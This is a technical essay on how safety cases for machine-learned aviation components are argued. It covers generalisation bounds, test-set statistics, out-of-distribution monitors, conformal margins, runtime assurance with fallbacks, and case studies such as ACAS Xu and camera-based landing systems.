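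The design also prevents the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues described. The small network uses ReLU activations, so the inputs to its last layer are never negative, and Meinke and colleagues make all the weights in that layer negative. These inputs grow as a sample gets farther from the training data, which lowers p_in and, with it, the combined confidence.

The bound is useful only if p_in is low for the unfamiliar image. The small network learns to give such images a low value from examples that the developers supply, and no proof ensures that it will do the same for a hazard unlike any of them. If it wrongly rates a taxiway as familiar, with p_in at 0.98, the bound is about 0.98 and doesn't rule out a confident mistake. The proof also covers only small pixel changes to particular images, so it leaves the same gaps between test images as a proof of robustness does.

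## How testing bounds the failure rate

The first claim in the safety case is that the network's error rate on familiar inputs is no higher than a stated limit. Engineers can't observe the true rate directly, so they count the errors on a finite set of images and use statistics to work out how much higher the true rate could be than the measured one.

### The generalisation gap

A network usually makes fewer errors on its training images than on new ones, because training fitted the weights to those particular images. EASA calls the difference the generalisation gap:

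G = |E_out − E_in|

E_in is the average error on the training data, and E_out is the average error to expect in operation. A generalisation bound states that the gap between them, G, is smaller than some number with probability 1 − δ. The δ accounts for the chance of collecting unrepresentative training data. If δ is 5% and many companies each collected their own training set, the bound would be wrong for at most about one company in twenty.

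EASA's concept paper prints a bound that goes back to work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971:

G < √( (d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n )

Here n is the number of training examples and log is the natural logarithm. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the network's design is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the design could fit every possible combination of yes-or-no labels, given the right weights. If a design could fit any labels to 100,000 training images, a perfect score on those images is no evidence that the network has learned anything.

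With a million training examples, a VC dimension of 100,000 and δ at 5%, the gap between the error rates on training data and new data could be as large as 0.55. A network that errs on 1% of its training images might err on 56% of new ones, worse than a coin toss. Reducing the gap to 0.01 would take about 12 billion examples. The VC dimension also tends to grow with the number of weights, so the bound would be even looser for many networks. It is loose because it must hold for every network the design could produce and for every distribution of data.

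PAC-Bayes bounds are often tighter because they depend on what training did to the network. The engineers choose a probability distribution over the weights before seeing the data, and training produces a second distribution. The bound grows with the distance between the two, written KL. One common form is

G ≤ √( (KL + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

With 60,000 examples, a KL divergence of 5,000 gives a gap of 0.20, and a KL divergence of 50 gives 0.02. The guarantee applies to the average error of networks with weights drawn at random from the second distribution, so it does not automatically cover the single network a company installs.

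### Bounds computed for aviation networks

EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP research project, describes tests of such bounds on real networks. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis did the work under contract. They began with six small networks that sort pictures of clothing into ten classes. The measured gap in average loss, which scores how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct answers, was at most 0.4. The bounds they could compute after training ranged from 1.2 to 147. A network that gave all ten classes the same probability would have a loss of 2.3.

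They then redesigned one network to have only about 425,000 weights. One of its bounds fell from 14.4 to 0.8, while its accuracy on test images dropped from 91% to 89%. Even the better bound guaranteed only that the network would give the right class a probability of about 37% on average.

The table shows the range of four bounds, three of them PAC-Bayes bounds, for three aviation networks after training:

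| Network | Weights | Smallest bound | Largest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding dents in aircraft skin | 7 million | 15 | 4,642 |
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | 310 million | 7 | 16,425 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 0.008 | 0.1 |

The bounds for the two large networks are useless, and the project estimated that tight ones would need more than a billion training examples. It also found that the useless bounds pass the check in EASA's objective LM-14, because the gap on the test data is smaller than 15. A company could therefore meet that objective with a bound that guarantees nothing.

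The bounds for ACAS Xu are tight, but they are least needed there because a complete table of correct answers exists. They also do not bound how often the network gives wrong advice. The network estimates a cost for each possible turn and recommends the turn with the lowest cost. Two costs can differ by only 1%, so the project warned that errors above about 0.2% in each estimate could change the recommendation.

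Adding altered copies of the training images does not solve the shortage of data. When the project added rotated and shifted copies of the clothing pictures, the test error fell until the training set reached about 100,000 images, then rose. By that point the copies had begun to outnumber the originals, and the error rose because the set no longer resembled the test data.

In *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, a thesis written with Airbus, Vidot (2022) used PAC-Bayes theory to bound a classifier's average error over random perturbations. The classifier takes a majority vote among many simpler ones. This average is easier to relate to a failure rate than a certified radius is. The experiments used small tasks, such as telling a handwritten 1 from a 7, which are much simpler than processing images from a landing camera.

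### What a separate test set can show

If the engineers fix the network first and then test it on images that played no part in its development, the size of the network stops mattering. Hoeffding's inequality gives

E_out ≤ E_test + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) )

where n is now the number of test images. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.012, compared with 0.55 from a million training images and the VC bound. This is the option EASA suggests to applicants for now.

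A margin of 0.012 is still far too large if the tolerable error rate is one in 100,000. Hoeffding's inequality has to work for any error rate, and a test with no failures at all supports a stronger conclusion. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

n ≈ 3/p

A company that wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ needs about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. If it plans from the start to allow one failure, it needs about 474,000 trials.

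### From test images to flight hours

A low error rate per image can still mean frequent errors in operation. At 30 frames a second, a camera delivers 108,000 images an hour, so a network that errs on one image in 100,000 would produce about one wrong frame an hour. The system may be able to ignore a single wrong frame, but errors tend to occur in several consecutive frames.

In 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, gave the conversion:

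p = −log(1 − P) / (K · t)

If software receives ten inputs a second and the tolerable probability of failure during a ten-hour mission is 10⁻⁹, it may fail on at most about three inputs in 10¹⁵. At that rate, one failure would take 10¹⁰ hours to appear on average, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

The rule of three can be applied directly to the tolerable rates in the FAA's circular:

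| Severity | Tolerable rate per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | With 100 copies running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 4 months |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

Testing alone could plausibly be sufficient for a network whose failure has minor or major effects. These severities correspond to levels D and C, the levels to which regulators have so far restricted learned components.

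Faster testing helps most when a system receives few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing to a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission would take only 1.3 years. A landing camera receives far too many inputs to save this much time. A data centre could run the network on stored images much faster than real time, but three billion hours of video contain more than 300 trillion images, and someone has to collect them and establish the right answer for each.

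Repairing the software after each failure doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure rate had fallen steadily as its bugs were removed and assumed the trend would continue. On that assumption, its developers would have to find 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a different argument. If an assessor starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for some period without failing, they should give it only about an even chance of doing so again. Even 50% confidence in a billion failure-free hours would therefore require a billion failure-free hours of evidence. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically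 "relatively modest".

The numbers are less extreme for cars. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. That rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. A large commercial fleet can cover it much sooner, but only after an authority has allowed the fleet on the road.

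*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a company that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. This seems especially relevant to neural networks, because engineers can easily test them on large numbers of images once they have the labels.

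### What the arithmetic assumes

These calculations require independent test cases, correct labels, a test set that nobody has used before, and service conditions that match the test.

Video frames do not meet the first requirement because they are not independent. At 30 frames a second, a camera takes the required 300,000 images in less than three hours. The weather, light and runway would hardly change in that time, so the test would show very little about other airports. The test set that Dario and colleagues used for their landing monitors has 2,212 images but only 79 runways. If every image were independent, Hoeffding's margin would be 0.026. A safer method treats each runway as one case, scored by the share of its images that the network gets wrong, which gives a margin of 0.14.

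Related images also cause problems when they are divided between the training and test data. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), which describes an audit method developed with the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA, gives a medical example. The developers of a pneumonia detector randomly split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients into training and test sets. Many patients therefore appeared in both sets, and the network could recognise the patient instead of the disease. Its results got worse when the developers kept each patient's X-rays in a single set. EASA asks that the test set share no data point with the training data, but this would not have prevented the mistake because the X-rays themselves were different.

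Wrong labels matter more as the target failure rate gets lower. Suppose one label in 1,000 is wrong in a test set of 300,000. A network that matched every label would have given 300 wrong answers, and a perfect network would appear to fail 300 times. Testing for a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ therefore requires labels with an error rate below 10⁻⁵.

Repeated testing raises the chance that a network passes by luck. A network that fails on exactly one image in 100,000 has a 5% chance of passing the test with 300,000 images. If a company tests 20 such networks, each on fresh images, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Schweighofer and colleagues describe the usual correction, which divides the permitted chance of error by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each network would need about 600,000 images without a failure. Reusing the same images is worse, because the developers learn which ones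 the network fails on and can correct it on those images without correcting it on similar ones.

### When service differs from the test

A company usually collects test images where and when it can, so the mix of conditions will differ from the mix in service. In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound on how much this can matter:

E_service ≤ E_test + D + λ

Two networks of the same design may disagree with each other more or less often on test inputs than on inputs in service. D is the largest difference between these two rates of disagreement over all pairs of such networks, and it lies between 0 and 1. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single network of that design could achieve on the two sets of inputs.

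Suppose the network gets 0.1% of test images wrong, all the test images are clear, and a tenth of the images in service are foggy. If the design is flexible enough to tell fog from clear air, D can reach 0.1. The bound on the error rate in service is then at least 10.1%, about a hundred times the tested rate. This bound is pessimistic but not unreasonable, because a network that fails on every foggy image could produce the same test result. Engineers can estimate D from unlabelled images, but they need labelled images from service to measure λ.

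Reweighting gives a more useful answer if the test contains every condition but in the wrong proportions. Each test error counts in proportion to

w(x) = p_service(x) / p_test(x)

For example, 90% of the test images might be clear, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% hazy, with an error rate of 5%. The plain average is 1.4%. If half of the images in service are hazy, each hazy test image gets a weight of 5 and each clear one a weight of 0.56, and the estimate rises to 3%. The weighting also makes the estimate less precise, so 10,000 weighted test images give only about as much precision as 3,600 unweighted ones. The method assumes that the right answer for a given image is the same in testing and in service. With raw images, the engineers also have to estimate the weights.

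If the test contains no foggy images, p_test is zero for them and the weight is undefined. The error rate in fog can't be calculated from results on clear images. If the test were a truly random sample of the images seen in service, missing a rare condition would matter little, because a condition that affects one image in a million can add at most one error per million images. A condition that is common in service but missing from the test can add many errors that the test doesn't measure.

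Even careful attempts to match the original conditions can fail. Schweighofer and colleagues mention a new ImageNet test set that researchers built by following the original collection procedure. The best classifiers still did worse on it than on the original test set.

### Intervals around the output

A failure rate measures only how often answers are wrong. For a position estimate, it may be more useful to know how far off the answer could be. Conformal calibration, which detectors use to control false alarms, can also bound the size of this error.

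*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to a network that draws a box around the runway. The landing system crops the image to this box and looks for the runway's corners there, so a box that cuts off part of the runway can be worse than one that is slightly too large.

For each calibration image, they measured how far the true runway stuck out beyond the box on each of the four sides. To keep the total chance of failure below α, they allowed each side a quarter of it. The margin for a side is then the value in position

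⌈(1 − α/4)(n + 1)⌉

when the n measurements for that side are in increasing order and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 calibration images and α at 30%, this is the 925th value. The system adds the four margins to every new box, and the enlarged box contains the whole runway with probability at least 1 − α.

The two runway detectors scored 96.9% and 98.1% on the standard measure, which only requires a predicted box to overlap the true one enough. When the box also had to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to 0.8% and 1.3%. Widening the boxes by an average of 7 to 12 pixels on each side raised the stricter scores to between 53% and 57%. The enlarged boxes averaged about 190 to 200 pixels across, and between 74% and 77% of them contained the whole runway, slightly more than the target of 70%.

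A target of 70% is far too low for a landing system. A stricter target makes the boxes larger, as Zouzou and colleagues note, and also requires more data. To allow one failure in 100,000, the formula requires at least 399,999 calibration images, and with exactly that number, each margin would equal the largest miss in the set.

The guarantee holds on average over all images, so the boxes could be reliable close to the runway and unreliable at a distance. It covers only runways the network has found, because there is no box to enlarge when the network misses one. As with detectors, the calibration images have to match the conditions in service. Zouzou and colleagues point to work that uses networks with a known Lipschitz constant to keep conformal guarantees valid when someone alters the input slightly, but this method would not help with a new kind of scenery.

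*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* took another approach and trained a network to predict an uncertainty for each runway corner in each image, so that the interval can widen when the image is difficult. It also adapted a consistency check from satellite navigation. Four corners supply eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and attitude involve only six unknowns, so the system can detect and reject corners that do not fit together. The predicted uncertainties matched the actual errors well on its runway images, but unlike conformal margins, they have no proven coverage. Zouzou and colleagues suggest applying conformal calibration to a network that already estimates its uncertainty.

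### Testing against a defined population

*MLEAP*, the summary of the EASA project by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, recommends supplementing generalisation bounds with statistical tests, simulations of different conditions and conformal prediction. All of these need a clear description of the inputs the results are meant to cover, and an ODD supplies only part of it. For instance, the approach cone of Dario and colleagues limits the distance to the runway but does not specify what share of images should come from each distance. Two test sets could therefore both satisfy the ODD and give very different error rates.

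The audit method of Schweighofer and colleagues fills this gap with what they call a stochastic application domain definition. It has three parts:

- how the inputs arise and where the system will operate
- the technical requirements for an input, such as camera settings and resolution
- a sampling procedure precise enough for an outsider to draw a new independent sample

A system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts shows why sampling matters. Of these parts, 80% are blue and 20% are red. In a random sample, the system could reach 80% accuracy by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong. If the sample contains equal numbers of each colour, 80% accuracy means that the system gets at least 60% of the red parts right.

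For a landing camera, a random sample of approaches would give the overall failure rate needed for the hazard analysis, but it might contain very few hazy images. A sample with equal numbers from each condition would reveal poor performance in haze. If the company knows how common each condition is, it could collect the equal sample and weight the results accordingly to get the overall rate.

The auditors also require the company to set minimum performance levels, based on a risk analysis, and to show statistically that the system exceeds them. Suppose the minimum accuracy is 90% and the test uses the usual 5% significance level. A system that gets 94 of 100 cases right does not pass, because a system with exactly 90% accuracy would do at least that well about 12% of the time. A system that gets 188 of 200 right has the same measured accuracy but passes, because that chance falls to about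 3%.

This method makes a result repeatable, but it still depends on judgement because people can interpret the written definition differently. Two engineers who disagree about what "light haze" means, for example, could draw different samples and measure different failure rates for the same network. Schweighofer and colleagues accept that readings will differ, so they borrow an idea from product liability law and ask how an average informed user would understand the definition.

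## Whether the pieces add up to a safety argument

A safety case has to combine the evidence about failure rates, robustness and monitoring into one argument about the whole system. For a network with a monitor and a fallback, the argument rests on six premises:

1. The ODD covers every condition in which people will use the system.
2. On familiar inputs, the network errs no more often than a stated rate.
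3. Small changes to those inputs, such as camera noise, do not raise that rate.
4. The monitor detects unfamiliar inputs.
5. The fallback is safe and takes over in time.
6. The network on the aircraft is the one that the company checked.

The conclusion depends on all six pieces. A company could prove that its landing camera has a very low failure rate on familiar images, but the camera would still be unsafe if the fallback took over too late.

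An ODD's completeness is hard to check because nobody can list the conditions they haven't thought of. Hodge and colleagues add that safety guarantees no longer hold outside the ODD and that, in a complex environment, it is not easy to tell when a system has left it. If a car can drive itself anywhere, its ODD is the whole world, so no input can fall outside it, but the training data will still lack many of the conditions the car could meet.

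The premise about small changes usually covers only accidental ones, and the draft industry standard leaves out attacks. AIA, the American aerospace industry's trade association, calls for the standard's first edition to cover attacks in *Securing Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Aviation*.

The last premise is the reason to repeat tests after conversion. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, examining the software and hardware separately is not enough, so engineers have to test the network once it is part of the system.

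### One sum for the whole system

Suppose for now that the fallback never fails. The system then gives a wrong output only if the network errs and the monitor accepts the input. The risk per input is at most

P(familiar) · e + P(unfamiliar) · P(miss and error)

Here e is the error rate on familiar inputs. The last factor is the chance that, given an unfamiliar input, the monitor misses it and the network also errs. The true risk may be lower, because the sum counts all errors on familiar inputs, including any the monitor stops.

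Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the monitor misses 5% of these, and the network errs on half of them. If misses and errors are independent, the second term is

10⁻³ × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵

A test on 300,000 independent images without a failure would support an error rate of 10⁻⁵ on familiar inputs, which brings the total to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the remaining risk comes from unfamiliar inputs, which the test did not contain, so testing on ten times as many familiar images would only reduce the total to 2.6 × 10⁻⁵.

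At 30 frames a second, the second term alone means 2.7 undetected wrong frames per hour of camera use. These would tend to cluster, because fog or an odd-looking runway stays in view. If they came in ten-second bursts, there would be one burst about every 111 hours of use. A landing camera might run for only three minutes per flight hour, which would make it one burst about every 2,200 flight hours, or 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. That rate is tolerable if the failure is minor but 45 times too high if it is major.

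The figure of one unfamiliar input in 1,000 is an assumption, and a company would struggle to replace it with a measurement. It might try to work backwards from how often the monitor raises an alarm. If the monitor flags a share q of all inputs, catches a share t of the unfamiliar ones and has a false-alarm rate of a, then

P(unfamiliar) = (q − a) / (t − a)

With t at 95% and the false-alarm rate a at 5%, the monitor in the example would flag 5.09% of inputs, and the formula would correctly give a share of 0.001. But if the company thought the false-alarm rate was 4.9%, the formula would give 0.0021, more than double the true share. If the company thought the rate was 5.1%, the formula would give a negative share.

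People could instead examine a random sample of images from ordinary flights on which the camera records but its images are not used for steering. Among 10,000 independent images, they would expect about ten to be unfamiliar, which would put the true share between 5 and 18 in 10,000. They would have to agree on which images count as unfamiliar, and the sample could not include hazards that appear later.

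The 5% miss rate is also optimistic for inputs that resemble the training data. The best detector missed 65% of the images in the new ImageNet test by Rozumnyi and colleagues. That rate would raise the second term to 3.3 × 10⁻⁴.

### When the monitor and the network fail together

Multiplying the miss rate by the error rate assumes that the monitor is no more likely to miss an input when the network gets it wrong. Without this assumption, all we know is that the two cannot fail together more often than either fails alone:

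P(miss and error) ≤ min(P(miss), P(error))

In the example the limit is 5%, so the second term could be as high as 5 × 10⁻⁵, twice the earlier figure. A cautious company could use the higher figure, and then it would not need to know how often the network errs on unfamiliar inputs, which is hard to measure.

Independence matters much more when a company relies on several monitors. If two monitors each miss 5% of unfamiliar inputs and their misses are independent, only 0.25% of those inputs get past both. If they always miss the same inputs, the second monitor adds nothing and 5% get past both, which is 20 times as many.

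A monitor that uses the network's own features is especially likely to fail on the same inputs as the network. If a network computes the same features for a taxiway as for a runway, it will report a runway and the monitor will detect nothing unusual. The landing-camera tests by Dario and colleagues provide some evidence of shared failure. In heavy noise, their feature-based monitor was less likely to reject images the network got wrong than images it got right.

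A monitor that examines the image directly avoids this problem but still depends on the same camera. A separate sensor is a better safeguard, because whatever confuses a camera may not affect satellite navigation or radar. Aircraft designers already guard against shared causes of failure this way. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, assess a network that identifies the lamps connected to an aircraft's computers. They conclude that for emergency lighting, where one shared fault must not disable the function, parts of the system need redundant and dissimilar designs.

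### What happens after an alarm

Because the fallback can also fail, the sum needs another term, P(rejection) · f, where f is the probability that the fallback fails each time it takes over. With the monitor in the example and a fallback that fails once in 1,000 handovers, this term is about 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from false alarms. That is twice the risk from unfamiliar inputs that the monitor misses.

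The best threshold for the monitor therefore depends on how good the fallback is. The table compares two settings by adding the risk from missed inputs to the risk from failed handovers. It counts every rejected frame as a separate handover, which overstates the handover risk if rejections come in bursts.

| Monitor setting | Fallback fails once in 1,000 | Fallback fails once in 100 |
|---|---|---|
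| 5% false alarms, 5% misses | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1% false alarms, 20% misses | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

To be safest, the system should let more unfamiliar inputs through when its fallback is less reliable.

Runtime assurance is the general name for letting an unproven component operate within limits that proven components enforce. The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller runs the system most of the time, and a simple controller that engineers can fully verify stands by. The engineers first work out the recoverable set R, which contains every state from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. A switch leaves the complex controller in charge only while

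Reach(x, T) ⊆ R

where Reach(x, T) is the set of all states that the system could reach from its present state x in the time T that a handover takes.

Suppose an aircraft is rolling at 50 metres a second along a runway 45 metres wide, and its heading is off by 3 degrees. It drifts sideways at 2.6 metres a second, so if detecting the problem and handing over to the backup takes two seconds, it drifts 5.2 metres. If it drifts another 10 metres while the backup straightens it, detection and handover must begin before the aircraft is 7.3 metres from the centre line, even ignoring the width of the landing gear. A perfectly reliable detector that took five seconds would be too late for an aircraft that started on the centre line.

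ASTM F3269, an industry standard practice, applies this approach to aircraft functions that are too complex to verify in the usual way. Developers provide their strongest evidence for the monitor, the switch and the backup.

Simplex does not need to detect unfamiliar inputs, because its switch depends only on where the aircraft is and where it could go. This suits a network that chooses manoeuvres from reliable measurements. It is much harder to apply to a landing camera, because the network's job there is to estimate the aircraft's position. If that estimate wrongly puts the aircraft on the centre line, a switch that relies on it will not act. The switch needs another source of position, and the company then has to explain what the camera adds. It could reasonably answer that the other source is accurate enough to catch a dangerous error but not to steer by.

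### Writing the argument down

In 2021, safety engineers at the University of York published AMLAS, a guide to building a safety case for a learned component. Its six stages are setting the scope of the safety case, writing the component's requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. For each stage, the guide provides a pattern that connects a claim to the reasoning and evidence behind it.

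The review by Hodge and colleagues, which shares two authors with the work above, describes a similar sequence. Engineers start with the hazards of the whole system and work out how the network could contribute to each one. This gives them safety requirements for the network, which they use to plan the data. Independent testers then check the trained model, and if it fails, the developers go back to collect more data or revise the requirements. The deployment plan must say what the system does immediately after an alarm and how the company will correct the cause. In service, the system logs anything that would invalidate the safety case.

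For a landing camera, a hazard such as "the aircraft leaves the runway" might lead to a limit on the error in the estimated runway position, and then to a requirement for test images in crosswinds. A reviewer could follow these links and notice gaps, such as a lack of evidence for the claim about the fallback. But a well-organised safety case could still rest on a guess about how often unfamiliar inputs occur.

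### An adviser for cruising altitude

Recommended Cruise Level, Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude network, replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins and the FAA chose the network as a first case because a failure would have little effect on safety.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that Collins sent the FAA a white paper on the network's design and ODD, the training data and procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper on the method of showing compliance. Approval of a particular product is a separate step.

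The six premises are fairly easy to support here. The network's inputs describe a flight rather than a scene, so engineers can check their ranges directly. If the original algorithm is available, it can supply the right answer for as many test cases as they want. The fallback is a pilot, who can ignore the suggestion. A missing suggestion does no harm, and a bad one would probably waste some fuel. At level D, 3,000 hours without a failure would be enough to support the claim that the network meets the tolerable failure rate.

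The case shows that the FAA will accept evidence about a neural network within its existing process. It provides little evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because the safety argument barely depends on detecting them.

Other developers have started with advice to pilots. Ryan reports that FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty, was one of ten finalists in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September 2026. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, stresses that the pilot makes the decision. Bezzecchi and colleagues had expected EASA to grant its first formal approvals of AI systems by the end of 2025.

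### Collision avoidance with a table in reserve

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses tables to work out the best turn in any encounter. The tables take up about 4 GB, but Christensen and colleagues cite a current flight management computer with only 512 MB of memory. Engineers therefore tried replacing the tables with neural networks. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a network used a thousandth of the memory and improved the system's performance in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

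Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* that most verification work had examined the networks' individual answers. This was not enough to show that such networks are safe, because a collision depends on a series of answers, and each turn the aircraft makes changes the situation in which the network gives its next one.

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey and colleagues combined networks with parts of the original tables. They divided the possible encounters into small boxes bounded by neighbouring table entries. A box passed if the network could give only advisories that the table could also give there. In 87% of boxes, the table allows only one advisory, so the network has to match it exactly to pass.

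They first ran a fast but incomplete verifier, which took about 15 minutes, and then spent 48 to 63 hours on the undecided boxes with slower, more precise tools. For each box that failed, they kept the relevant part of the table. In flight, a small program checks which box the encounter is in and uses either the network or the table.

This design satisfies the premises in a way that no camera system can. The tables define the range of permitted encounters and the right answer for each. Engineers have already found every box where the network could disagree with the tables, so the program doesn't have to judge whether an input looks unusual. The fallback is part of an accepted design and is immediately available. Both terms of the risk sum are zero when measured against the tables.

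The proof covers only part of the full system, however. Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds of both aircraft and considered only encounters in which the aircraft have already lost vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes. Including all the speeds would give about 36.8 million, 121 times as many. If the running time grew in proportion, the slower tools would need eight to eleven months.

Christensen and colleagues checked two simplified systems at every grid point instead. The complete designs took 4.8 MiB for horizontal advice and 223 MiB for vertical advice, and each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond. But real encounters fall between the grid points. The simplified systems move each encounter to the nearest point, whereas the original tables blend the values of several neighbouring points, so the two can give different advice. The horizontal design also has only 53,792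 grid points, whereas Christensen and colleagues estimate that one section of the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion.

Showing that the networks agree with the tables doesn't show that the tables are right. Damour and colleagues therefore included possible objections, called defeaters, in their safety case of about 120 elements. One is that the standard tables might not be sufficient evidence. They answered it with simulations comparing how aircraft behave under the tables and under the networks. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* later organized evidence for ACAS Xu by the objectives of the planned industry standard.

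### Cameras for landing and traffic

A camera network has no table to fall back on. After an earlier project on landing guidance, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean studied a camera network that detects other aircraft (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*). Their safety argument combines generalisation bounds with runtime monitoring and with tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next. They call a check that the inputs fit the right distribution "an essential prerequisite to guarantee performance on unseen data".

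Tracking helps with isolated errors. If the network errs independently on 1% of frames, the chance that it errs on five particular frames in a row is one in ten billion. But if it overlooks a grey aircraft against a grey cloud, it will probably miss it in all five. The monitor may not catch the error either, because the image can look ordinary. The pilot is also a poor fallback, since an empty display gives no reason to look harder.

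*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA-sponsored study, examines a much more critical use: a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown. It has cameras on the nose and both wings, each with its own input filter and network. The networks estimate the aircraft's sideways position and heading, a flight management computer combines the three results, and the autopilot steers.

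The hazard analysis traces possible failures down to the networks. A robustness failure or an OOD input could make a network give the wrong correction, which could lead to wrong steering and a catastrophe. If the filters reject all three images, they prevent a wrong correction but leave the aircraft without steering data, which is also catastrophic. Every false alarm therefore adds to the risk unless something else can steer. A camera that guides the aircraft before touchdown has an easier fallback, because the aircraft can usually climb away and try again.

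Three cameras offer much less protection when their errors share a cause. Suppose each camera's channel is wrong on one image in 1,000 and the computer goes with the majority. If the errors are independent, two or more channels are wrong about three times in a million. But if a tenth of each channel's errors have a cause that affects all three, such as glare or darkness, the majority is wrong about once in 10,000, more than 30 times as often.

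The study's data suggest that darkness could be such a cause, because all three channels would probably become less accurate together at night. Paul and colleagues' small network, trained on 179,327 simulated runway images from morning, afternoon, night and overcast conditions, had a mean squared error between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions but 15.7 at night. A network trained only on morning images had an error of 2.3 in the morning and 103.4 at night, so more varied training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

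The images also cover only part of the proposed system. They all show one simulated runway from a camera on the right wing, so views from the nose and the left wing would be unfamiliar to the network. Before training, the developers shrank each image to 8 by 16 grey values, because a network with fewer inputs is easier to verify. But the averaging used to shrink an image may erase a vehicle on the runway from it before the network or its filter can react.

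Paul and colleagues base their safety argument on the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as another way to show compliance. Luettig and colleagues explain the three properties. Intent means that the specified behaviour is what people want. Correctness means that the system behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the system beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm. Innocuity seems the hardest to show for a camera network, because nobody can separate the weights that locate the runway from those that cause some other behaviour.

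### Architecture or network

Some engineers think safety should depend mostly on the system's architecture. Damour and colleagues note that aircraft designers regularly use approved fallbacks to reduce risk, and AVSI recommended limiting what a learned component can do. Neophytides (2026), in *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development*, finds that good technical performance is not enough without a deterministic fallback, among other things. The strongest example comes from Christensen and colleagues, who say that even their worst network could be certified because a table corrects all its errors, although a poor network needs a larger table.

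Others want proof about the network itself. *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* argues that networks replacing these lookup tables "cannot be certified for use on aircraft" unless engineers can exhaustively verify that the networks are safe. Slides by Cofer (2023) describe a formal analysis that found a problem in a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A fallback that took over only inside that distance might have had too little time.

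The FAA and EASA do not let a company provide weaker evidence for a network just because it is part of a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the network must meet the full requirements of its assigned level. This limits how much a company can gain from a good monitor and backup, although the architecture can still influence which level the safety analysis assigns.

Ford, an industry speaker who described Collins's work on the cruise-level function, argues in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* that a feature should be judged by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses. This works well when a test can cover the behaviour that matters, but a test of a landing camera would have to include conditions that nobody anticipated when collecting the images.

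Valentin combines both approaches. The network first estimates quantities people understand, such as the aircraft's sideways offset and heading, separately from aspects of appearance such as the time of day. Engineers can test whether changing the light affects the estimated offset, and runtime checks look for errors the design has not prevented. This gives a reviewer more to examine than a single output, though the tests still cover only the changes the engineers chose.

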